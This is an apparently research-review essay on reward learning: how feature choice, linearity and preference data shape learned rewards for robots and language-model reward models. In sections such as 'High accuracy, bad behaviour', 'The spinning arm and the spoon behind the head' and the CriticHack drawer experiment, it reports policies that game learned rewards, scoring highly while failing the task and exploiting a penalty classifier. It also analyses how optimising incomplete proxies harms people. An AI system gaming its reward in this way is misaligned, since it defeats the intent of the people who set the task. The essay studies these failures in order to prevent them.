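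Real learners need far less data than either bound suggests. In the grid experiment, a learner with 64 block features came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. About one block in ten carried any reward, and the learner needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it which ones. The reward was linear in both versions and only the list of features changed, so this is good evidence that the choice of features made the difference. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the learner reproduced each of five driving styles from a single two-minute drive in that style.

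Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied IRL without features. They proved that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. Their learner is given the optimal policy and has to find a reward that produces it, so their samples aren't comparable with the demonstrations in the table. But the result does show that when a learner treats every state separately, the number of samples it needs grows faster than the number of states.

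A short list can also introduce error that more demonstrations can't reduce. If the best weighted sum of the listed features still differs from the true reward by up to 0.05 in some state, Syed and Schapire's theorem adds twice that amount, 10 per cent of the maximum, to the possible loss. That is all the loss permitted in the example above.

### Learning from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a linear reward fitted to people's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. They proved that the fitted weights converge on the true ones, but only in a restricted sense. The measure of error is, in essence, the average squared mistake in the predicted reward difference over the n pairs in the data:

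error = (1/n) Σ [(ŵ − w)·(φ(Aᵢ) − φ(Bᵢ))]²

Here ŵ is the fitted weight vector and w is the true one. With d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed to reach the same error.

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) study the case where only r of the d features affect people's choices and the learner doesn't know which. The best achievable error is then proportional to r·ln(d/r)/n. If 4 features out of 100 matter, the error, leaving out constants, is 100/n for a learner that treats all the features alike, 13/n for one that assumes only a few matter, and 4/n for one that knows which four. Most of the reduction in error is therefore possible without a human-supplied list.

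That saving is harder to achieve in practice. The procedure with the best rate has to try all 3.9 million possible sets of four features. The practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to 0. Yao and colleagues prove that it does nearly as well, but only under a condition that rules out strong correlations between features.

They also tried the penalty on a reward model for a language model. They froze a small Llama model, used the 2,048 numbers from its second-last layer as features and learned only the weights. The penalty improved accuracy on held-out human choices by at least 3 per cent. The learner gave a nonzero weight to about 4.5 per cent of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5 per cent with 3,200, so the length of the short list depended partly on the amount of data. When they trained the whole network, the gain in accuracy was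 only 0.9 per cent. They didn't train any policies on these rewards.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail even though the reward converges. The error is measured only on the kinds of difference that appear in the comparisons, and an optimiser may choose behaviour of a kind that nobody compared. This can happen even when the true reward is linear in the features supplied, so a correct list still needs varied data. A pessimistic version of the method, which judges policies by unfavourable weights that are still compatible with the data, produces good policies if the comparisons cover enough of the relevant behaviour. Their analysis also gave the first bound of this type for maximum-entropy IRL.

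### Two features that move together

Suppose that in every trajectory a person judges in the coffee task, someone is sitting right at the laptop, so the robot's hand is always equally far from both. The reward is w₁ times the laptop distance plus w₂ times the person distance, which here equals (w₁ + w₂) times the shared distance. Choices between these trajectories may establish that the weights sum to 1, but not what each weight is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives the general rule that comparisons can identify only those directions in the weights that change reward differences.

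Now the person moves to the other side of the table. One path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person, and another passes 60 from the laptop and 10 from the person. With distances in tens of centimetres, these four rewards fit the training data equally well:

| Weights (laptop, person) | Score of path near laptop | Score of path near person | Predicted chance of choosing the path near the person |
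|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 6 | 99.3% |
| (½, ½) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 6 | 1 | 0.7% |
| (3, −2) | −9 | 16 | almost 100% |

The scores of the two paths differ by 5(w₁ − w₂), and the training data don't limit w₁ − w₂. Under the last reward, the robot even scores higher for getting close to the person. The teaching risk is 0 here because the learner observes both distances.

A few choices between these two paths would help, but ten thousand more comparisons in which the person is at the laptop would not. Without those choices, a learner that starts with both weights at 0 and follows the gradient changes them by equal amounts and arrives at (½, ½). The robot then values a centimetre of distance from the laptop exactly as much as a centimetre from the person, because of how the algorithm works and not because of anything the person chose.

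This matters even when features don't match perfectly. If the two distances have a correlation of 0.99 across the comparisons, the learner needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons to find the split as it would if they were uncorrelated.

A shorter list leaves fewer ties like this. In the Llama experiment, 800 comparisons can constrain at most 800 directions in the weights, which leaves at least 1,248 of the 2,048 directions unconstrained. With four features, four suitably different comparisons are enough to constrain every direction, but a learner needs more than four for a good estimate because the answers are noisy.

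But a short list removes ties by assuming that the omitted features don't matter. If an engineer lists only laptop distance, the learner gives it a weight of 1. That is correct if the person was protecting the laptop. If the person was worried about spilling coffee on the colleague, the learner assigns the same weight with the same certainty and is completely wrong, even though the training data look the same in both cases.

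Some ambiguity remains even when the list is complete and the features are distinct. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A person who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only in the second case. Even unlimited comparisons of single outcomes can't distinguish the two reward functions, although each has just three weights. A better feature list wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from the kind of question the person answers.

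### Rewards that people can read

When Abbeel and Ng demonstrated a careful driving style in their simulator, the learner's weight on collisions was −0.077 and its largest positive weight was on the right-hand lane. When they demonstrated hitting as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. Anyone who read the second list would see that the reward favours collisions and should not be used in a car. They could also make it penalise collisions by changing the sign of that weight. This would not be possible in a neural network with thousands of weights, because no single weight stands for collisions.

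People can also tell the learner what they know about named features. In Syed and Schapire's method, a person states whether each feature is good or bad, and the learner can use this to outperform a poor demonstrator instead of copying their mistakes.

The weights can still mislead. Abbeel and Ng say the weights they found generally make sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. A reader who saw the weights (3, −2) in the example above would conclude that the person wants the robot close to people, although (0, 1) fits the same choices. The weights also depend on units, so measuring a distance in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its weight by 100. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on the correct scale for each feature.

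Nonlinear rewards can also be readable. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned reward trees for three simulated aircraft tasks. A reward tree sorts each moment of a flight by yes-or-no rules, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives the same reward to every moment in the same group, or leaf. Bewley and colleagues trained trees and neural networks on 1,000 preferences that a program generated from a known reward. They then measured the performance lost by using each learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the performance lost by acting at random. The median loss for trees was 12, 4 and 5 per cent in the three tasks, while for neural networks it was no more than 3 per cent in any task.

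The best tree for a task in which the agent follows another aircraft had 17 leaves. It used all four features of the true reward and captured the altitude limit of 50, below which the true reward is strongly negative. The researchers could also see its faults. The ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20, but no rule in the tree used a distance below 43.3, and some rules used features that don't affect the true reward. The researchers traced the low reward for flying below the limit to 30 moments in four flights, and to 49 preferences that all went against those flights.

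So people can inspect a reward that isn't a weighted sum, provided it is small and uses features they recognise. The trees did worst in the one task whose true reward was a simple linear function, which a tree can only approximate in steps. In the task with the altitude limit, a reward linear in altitude couldn't drop suddenly at 50 unless someone supplied "below 50" as a separate feature. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees come closer to matching networks as the true reward becomes less linear, but say this needs more experiments. They read the trees themselves and haven't tested whether other people can find the faults.

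### Any reward can be made linear

Linearity alone does not rule out any reward function. Knox and colleagues note that with finitely many states and actions, one can create a feature for each possible transition that is 1 when that transition occurs and 0 otherwise. Every reward function is then a weighted sum of these features, with each weight equal to the reward for one transition.

Giving each transition its own feature stops a reward learner from generalising. Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with four possible moves. The true reward has six components: the two road surfaces, coins, roadblocks, sheep and the destination. A reward with transition features is also linear and differs only in its choice of features, but it has about 400 weights instead of six. A learner that finds out a coin is good in one cell learns nothing about coins in other cells,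 and it has to start again on a new map.

Large neural reward models are linear in this sense as well. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers often build one by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single score. That score is typically a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) describes a linear reward on fixed features as a widely used assumption. Results based on this assumption apply equally to thousands of unnamed features, so they are weak evidence about features that people choose.

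A linear reward also keeps rising or falling at the same rate outside the range of the training data. Suppose the robot has learned to score 1 point for every 10 centimetres from the laptop and 5 points for keeping the cup upright. If the distance was between 10 and 50 centimetres in training, moving further away could gain at most 4 points, which was less than the 5 lost by tipping the cup. On a longer table the arm might reach 150 centimetres from the laptop, but only by tipping the cup. That scores 15 points, against 10 for holding the cup upright at 50 centimetres, so the robot spills the coffee.

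An engineer can prevent this by using a feature that stops increasing at 50 centimetres. The reward is still linear in the features, so this fix is also a choice of features. A reward tree doesn't have the problem because the reward is constant within each leaf, but this also means the robot gets no guidance about differences within a leaf.

### What the linear form adds

The learner needs less data, has fewer candidate rewards to consider and produces readable terms mainly because of the choice of features. A small nonlinear model with the same inputs could have the same advantages. The linear form makes the mathematics simpler.

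A policy's value depends only on its feature expectations, so an engineer can calculate how badly a learner could be doing. Brown and Niekum (2017) show in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the worst possible loss equals the largest gap between demonstrator and learner in any one feature. This worst case occurs when the demonstrator cares only about that feature.

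Abbeel and Ng's driving results, for example, cover six of the 15 features. For the careful style, the largest gap among these is in the left lane, where the demonstrator spent 13.3 per cent of the time and the learner 9.0 per cent. On those six features, the learner can therefore lose at most about 0.04 of reward per step, whatever the true weights are. For the style that aims at other cars, the largest gap is 0.15, in the middle lane, and an engineer could ask for more demonstrations that involve that lane.

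Brown and Niekum consider this check too pessimistic, because the worst-case weights may be very unlikely given the demonstrations. Their method samples many plausible sets of weights and calculates the loss under each, which gives tighter bounds. It also needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. They suggest that a hospital robot learning to lift patients could keep requesting demonstrations until the bound was low enough. But both calculations include only the features on the list, so the bound can be low even if the robot hurts people in a way no feature measures.

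## What happened in experiments when features were added to or removed from a reward model?

Haug and colleagues tested only linear learners. Tien, He and colleagues studied neural networks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They changed which inputs a reward network received, trained policies on the learned rewards, and checked how the policies behaved.

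### High accuracy, bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues ran their three main tasks in simulation. In Reacher, a two-joint arm brings its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each simulator comes with a reward function, which they treated as the true reward and kept from the learner.

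A program supplied the preferences. Tien and colleagues first trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it while replacing a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They compared every pair of the resulting 324 trajectories, 52,326 pairs in total, and the program always preferred the one with the higher true reward. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, learned a reward from these choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The results are averages over three runs:

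| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. To check whether poor policy training had instead caused the low success rates, they scored both policies on the learned reward. In all three tasks, the unsuccessful policy scored higher. In Reacher it scored 45.0, against 3.4 for the policy that usually reached the target. The low success rates therefore came from an incorrect learned reward rather than poor policy training.

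More comparisons helped in some tasks but not others. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 0.06 to 0.60, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 0.013. In Reacher, the reward model's accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, while the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The largest dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because all its comparisons come from 324 recordings of one expert with different amounts of noise.

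HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was a partial exception. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward about equally. With 52,326, it scored the policy trained on the true reward clearly higher. The policies trained on the learned reward still did worse, but for the largest dataset Tien and colleagues attribute this mainly to policy training. They think the true reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

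### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

To find the causes, Tien and colleagues calculated how much each learned reward changed with each input. In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The recordings contained a slight correlation between joint speed and true reward, and the network had learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus did little harm in the comparisons, where the network correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the policy could spin the arm much faster than in any of the recordings, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed the reward lost by missing the target.

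In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. The network's inputs included the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, which might be −30 when the spoon is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and 20 when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind it. While the spoon stays in front, a reward that rises with this number rewards getting closer. In most of the recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so they gave little evidence that the reward should fall once the spoon passes the mouth. A similar error affected Itch Scratching, where the learned reward also favoured movement in two of the arm's joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch without scratching it.

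A linear reward on the same inputs would not have prevented the error in Feeding. As the spoon moves past the mouth, a weighted sum of signed differences must keep rising or keep falling, so it can't be higher at the mouth than on both sides of it. With the distance to the mouth as a feature, a single negative weight would be enough. The true reward in Reacher is minus the distance to the target, minus the squared size of the action, so it is linear in those two quantities but not in the raw inputs. Tien and colleagues tested only neural networks, so their results support choosing the inputs well, but they aren't evidence for making the reward linear.

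### Taking inputs away

The Reacher network took 13 numbers as input, eight of which don't affect the true reward: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joint speeds and the coordinates of the target. The fingertip's position relative to the target does affect the reward, but it was a separate input. Tien and colleagues call inputs that don't affect the reward distractors. In an experiment with 7,140 comparisons, they removed the distractors in steps, and performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing all of them improved performance drastically. The network could then no longer reward joint speed directly, because joint speed was no longer an input. Accuracy on unseen comparisons improved only slightly, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen little reason to remove the distractors.

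In Feeding, 21 of the 40 inputs are distractors, but removing them did not help. Tien and colleagues explain that the main fault involves a relevant input, the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which stays in the network without the distractors.

Removing distractors may also have had almost no room to improve success on Feeding. The researchers report a success rate of 0.97 with all inputs present, apparently from a larger network with three layers of 256 units. The distractor experiment may have used the same network, because their estimate of how far the policy's behaviour strayed from the recordings is 4.7 for the larger network, for the 0.97 result and for the distractor experiment.

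A larger network nearly solved Feeding without better features, which also weakens the case for adding them. But Tien and colleagues found no general benefit from size. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose with network size, then fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse.

In the opposite test, hiding the features that describe the food lowered the success rate in Feeding from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn the right reward without those features.

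Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found similar failures in gridworlds. In three of their six tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a network may learn to reward calm water anywhere. This happened in some runs but not others. In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. A method that picked informative trajectories and asked for a full ranking of them raised the average to 17.7 and lowered the standard deviation to 2.0. Chen and colleagues consider the statistical evidence for the improvement modest, and no method did well when the agent had to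 find a particular door.

Removing inputs is only safe if they are irrelevant. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, set supposedly irrelevant inputs to zero before passing them to a reward network. With a correct list of irrelevant inputs, the network ranked trajectories better than one that received every input. It did poorly when a language model wrote the list and made mistakes, probably because it lost inputs that mattered. Another method, which kept all the inputs but penalised the network for responding to those on the list, worked well even with the faulty lists.

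### The "scratched" feature

In the Itch Scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried adding comparisons, enlarging the network and removing distractors. The policies still failed to scratch the itch, even though the preferences contained no errors and the network received all the information the true reward uses.

A scratch counts only if the tool touches the skin close enough to the itch, has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network picked up simpler correlations that involved a few inputs and held throughout a trajectory, rather than learning this combination of conditions.

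They then added one input that indicates whether the robot has just made a successful scratch, and performance improved greatly. Their estimate of how far the policy strayed from the recordings also fell, from 15.6 to 8.6. The network's existing inputs already contained the information needed to compute this feature, so the improvement came from supplying it in a usable form.

This is the study's clearest result in favour of supplying features, but whoever writes the scratch detector has already specified the part of the reward that the network could not learn. This resembles the case in Haug and colleagues' corridor where the teacher supplies a feature close to the true weights.

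### Noisy preferences and attempted remedies

Tien and colleagues also made the preferences less reliable by having the program choose according to Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the better trajectory. This changed fewer than 3 per cent of its choices. Accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high, but the policies did much worse. Some rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

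EPIC measures the difference between two reward functions and is 0 when they are equivalent. In one Feeding case, EPIC was computed on the recorded behaviour, and the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect choices (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour that appeared during policy training, the noisy-choice reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so any test that used only the recordings would have favoured the wrong reward.

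Distractors made noisy preferences more harmful. In Feeding with distractors, the estimate of how far the policy strayed rose from 4.7 to 13.2 when preferences were noisy. Without distractors, it rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. Removing irrelevant inputs may therefore be worthwhile even in a task where it brings no benefit with perfect preferences, since real people's preferences are never perfect.

The policies went wrong by departing from the recorded behaviour, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for this. They trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from new behaviour, and reduced the learned reward by a penalty based on the classifier's output. The penalty did not help at any of the four strengths they tried. The policy learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse.

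In a test they call preliminary, Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training the reward and the policy. The reward model's accuracy remained high, but the policy still performed poorly. Chen and colleagues had better results from new queries, but they chose trajectories by how much each would reveal about the reward.

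### Linear rewards can fail in the same way

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) tested linear and neural rewards in five small simulated worlds with features supplied. They learned each reward from ranked trajectories in which some features always occurred together, then tested it in places where those features occurred separately. In WaterWorld, for example, the agent should avoid stepping in water. During training, the water is always in the same cells, so a learner can't tell whether the trajectories avoid the water or those locations. In the tests, the water is elsewhere.

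The table gives the average true reward in the test worlds. The middle column shows the results with added feedback from a tester, who compares two explanations of the learned reward and picks the one closer to the correct reasoning.

| World | Form of reward | Ranked trajectories only | With feedback on explanations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Linear | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
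| DogWalk | Linear | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Linear | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Neural network | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Neural network | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

All three linear rewards did badly without the extra feedback, although the list contained the relevant feature each time. Accuracy in the test worlds stopped improving after 128 trajectories of the same kind for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural ones. The trajectories contained no information that could separate the features, as with the laptop and the person who always sat next to it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with boxes whose size and colour always match, and ask people to give reasons for their choices.

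In LavaLand the training trajectories never include lava, so the learner can give the lava feature any weight and still fit them perfectly. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) describes a less obvious case in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole without running off its track. Kalra and Brown learned a reward tree from recordings of random actions, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the edge. The tree contained a rule for the pole's angle but no clear limit on the cart's position, even though position was among its inputs. The policy performed well when the cart started near the middle, which hid the fault.

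In Mahmud and colleagues' method, an explanation lists how much the reward would change with each feature. For a linear reward, these numbers are the weights, so writing the correct explanation would amount to stating the reward. A tester needs less knowledge to pick the better of two explanations, and 64 such choices were enough for the linear worlds.

The explanations have to include the sign of each effect. In DogWalk, a car must stop for dogs as well as people. When explanations gave only the size of each effect, the reward learner learned that dogs mattered but not whether they should raise or lower the reward. Its average score was −15.6, compared with −4.19 with no feedback.

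### Changing the features but keeping the reward linear

In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) used a linear reward for three control tasks and changed only the list of features. They started with the numbers that describe the state, added their squares and products as candidates, and had a program select the features that best predicted which trajectories were common among an expert's demonstrations. They compared the selected features with several other lists, including one they picked by hand using domain knowledge and trial and error.

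| Features in the linear reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Raw state | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by program | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Scores closer to the last row are better. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing up to a certain height and loses a point for every step it takes. The hand-picked features scored −500 there, as bad as random selection. They also failed in CartPole, where the true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays upright. A single well-chosen feature could express that reward, so the linear form did not cause the failure.

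The choice of features made a large difference, but people did not always choose well. Only the researchers chose features, and they were also proposing the rival method. Other experts might have picked better features.

A second study, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), also compared linear rewards with neural ones, using average true reward on four simulated walking and running robots. AIRL, one of the two neural methods tested, trains its reward network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. This network had 609 parameters, compared with 10 to 20 for the linear rewards on selected features.

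| Robot | Linear, features made by hand | Linear, features selected by program | Neural network (AIRL) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,991 | 5,514 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 1,233 | 3,108 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 975 | 2,110 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 1,095 | 2,236 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

This is close to the contrast in Bobu and colleagues' claim between a linear reward on supplied features and a network that reads the raw state. The linear reward did better than the network in all four tasks when a program selected its features, but worse in three of them when the features were made by hand. The methods also differ in how they train, and Baimukashev and colleagues say that the neural ones need more data than the 100 to 150 demonstrations available here. The results vary widely between trials, most of all for Ant. All the tests used the same environments as the demonstrations,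 so they measure performance, not safety in unfamiliar situations.

### Newer evidence from robots

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests that a supplied reward term can help even when its sign is wrong. Its method adds a network learned from preferences to a reward written by an engineer, such as one based on the distance from hand to object. In simulated tasks of unlocking a door and pressing a button, the written reward alone led to success rates of at most 60 per cent, while the combination reached 100 per cent. It still reached 100 per cent when the researchers reversed the sign of the written reward, because the network learned that people preferred behaviour with lower values of the reversed reward. But the method also worked well with a purely random written reward, so the preferences may have been nearly sufficient by themselves in these tasks.

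Ngui and colleagues tested whether better inputs could help a model distinguish two adjacent objects. They put a cup beside a laptop and tried to teach four models that only the laptop mattered. When they taught by moving the robot arm away, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. They then kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop. This time, a model with hand-built inputs, such as the distance from the hand to each object and the object's type, learned approximately the right feature. A model given only coordinates still couldn't connect the feature to the laptop, and two networks that had to learn the relations marked too large an area. So the learner needed both the right inputs and feedback that separated the objects. Ngui and colleagues provided the feedback themselves and measured the accuracy of the learned feature, not the robot's behaviour.

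Misidentification also occurs in large reward models that judge a robot from camera images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Robometer scores a random success higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure is opening the wrong drawer, this falls to 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

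Before training, the robot succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14 per cent. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11. Monitoring only the success rate would have missed the increase in these failures. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 2, a change within the margin of error. Most of the robot's early failures accomplished little and got low scores, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so training on Robometer's scores replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures.

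The same thing happened on a physical robot arm, where policies trained in simulation on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of 120 trials, compared with 10 per cent for policies trained on the completion signal. Luo and colleagues also found that gentler optimisation only slowed the increase in these failures.

Their remedy is similar to removing a distractor. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no credit, because the new images show that drawer in its original position. With these scores, success in simulation rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 2, about the same as with the completion signal. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 11 per cent. When Luo and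 colleagues rendered the images again without moving the objects back, the problem remained.

They also tried giving no reward whenever another drawer moved, but successful attempts often nudged other drawers slightly, so they lost their reward too. Putting the objects back avoids this, but it requires a simulator that can reset them during training and an instruction that names the right object.

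## What goes wrong when a feature that matters is missing?

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the true reward and could check whether the features covered it. Someone who writes a feature list for a real robot can't check this. The learner has to use the features it has to explain everything people do, so when a person corrects something those features don't cover, it may change the weight of a feature the correction wasn't about.

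### A correction credited to the wrong feature

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further from her body. The robot has no feature for that distance. Her push also changes the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

The robot uses a common rule for learning from pushes. It compares the trajectory it had planned with the one the push would produce, and adjusts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature:

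new weight = old weight + α × (feature after the push − feature before)

The constant α sets the size of the step. Suppose the coffee robot's list contains laptop distance, table height and uprightness, but not distance to the person. The person pushes the arm away, towards a laptop on the far side of the table. This moves the cup 20 centimetres further from the person, 15 centimetres closer to the laptop and 5 centimetres lower. If distances are measured in tens of centimetres, α is 0.5 and the weight on laptop distance starts at 1, one push lowers that weight to 0.25. A second identical push lowers it to −0.5, and the robot now scores higher for approaching the laptop.

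The correction seems to work at first because, on this table, moving the cup towards the laptop also moves it away from the person. If the person then sits beside the laptop, the same weights bring the cup towards both.

A complete feature list would not fully prevent this error, because a push changes several features at once. Ngui and colleagues mention an earlier method that reduced such errors by updating only the feature that changed most. In this example, the method would update distance to the person if that feature were on the list. Without it, the method updates laptop distance instead and makes the same mistake.

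Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. A learner can assign a probability to every possible set of weights, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it still assumes one of those sets is correct, when none of them may be.

### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

An incomplete list of features can cause harm even when the weights on it are right. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with several attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step until that reward is as high as possible.

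Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7:

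| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers benefit at first, then lose more than they gained. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the proxy could contain.

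They prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could increase the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a listed one. They note that this is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy must end badly for the person. Consider the set of possible states worth at least u to the person. If this set is bounded for every u, then optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the person's utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, boundedness means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some u, there is an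 incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to at least u.

For example, suppose the coffee robot can trade speed s₁ against safety s₂ one for one, so that s₁ + s₂ can't exceed 0. The true reward is (1 − e^(−s₁)) + (1 − e^(−s₂)), so each further gain in either attribute is worth less. The robot starts slow and safe, at (−2, 2), where the reward is −5.5. If it optimises only speed, the reward first rises to 0 at (0, 0), then falls back to −5.5 at (2, −2) and reaches −146 at (5, −5). The true reward is linear in its two terms, which are equally weighted features that level off. The robot has one of these features with the correct weight, but the linear form doesn't limit the loss from missing the other.

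### Which assumptions carry the result?

This result depends on diminishing returns. If the true reward were 2s₁ + s₂ instead, each step towards speed would gain 2 and lose 1, so optimising speed alone would help the person indefinitely, while optimising safety alone would harm them indefinitely. When attributes trade at a fixed rate and their value never levels off, the outcome depends on which attribute is missing.

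Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more general condition based on sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. The theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends towards 0 as the attribute grows. It also requires that utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and that raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource.

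The result also requires that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If safety can't fall below −2 in the example above, the robot ends up no worse than it started. In the recommender example, diversity effectively has a floor at 0, because the square of a negative number also counts against the limit of 100, so pushing diversity below 0 frees no resources. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some.

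The attributes also have to compete. On a wide table, the robot may be able to keep the cup far from both the laptop and the person, so omitting one might do little harm. On a narrow table, it has to choose, and it sacrifices the missing feature. Finally, the robot has to keep optimising. If it stopped at (0, 0), the person would have the best possible outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason.

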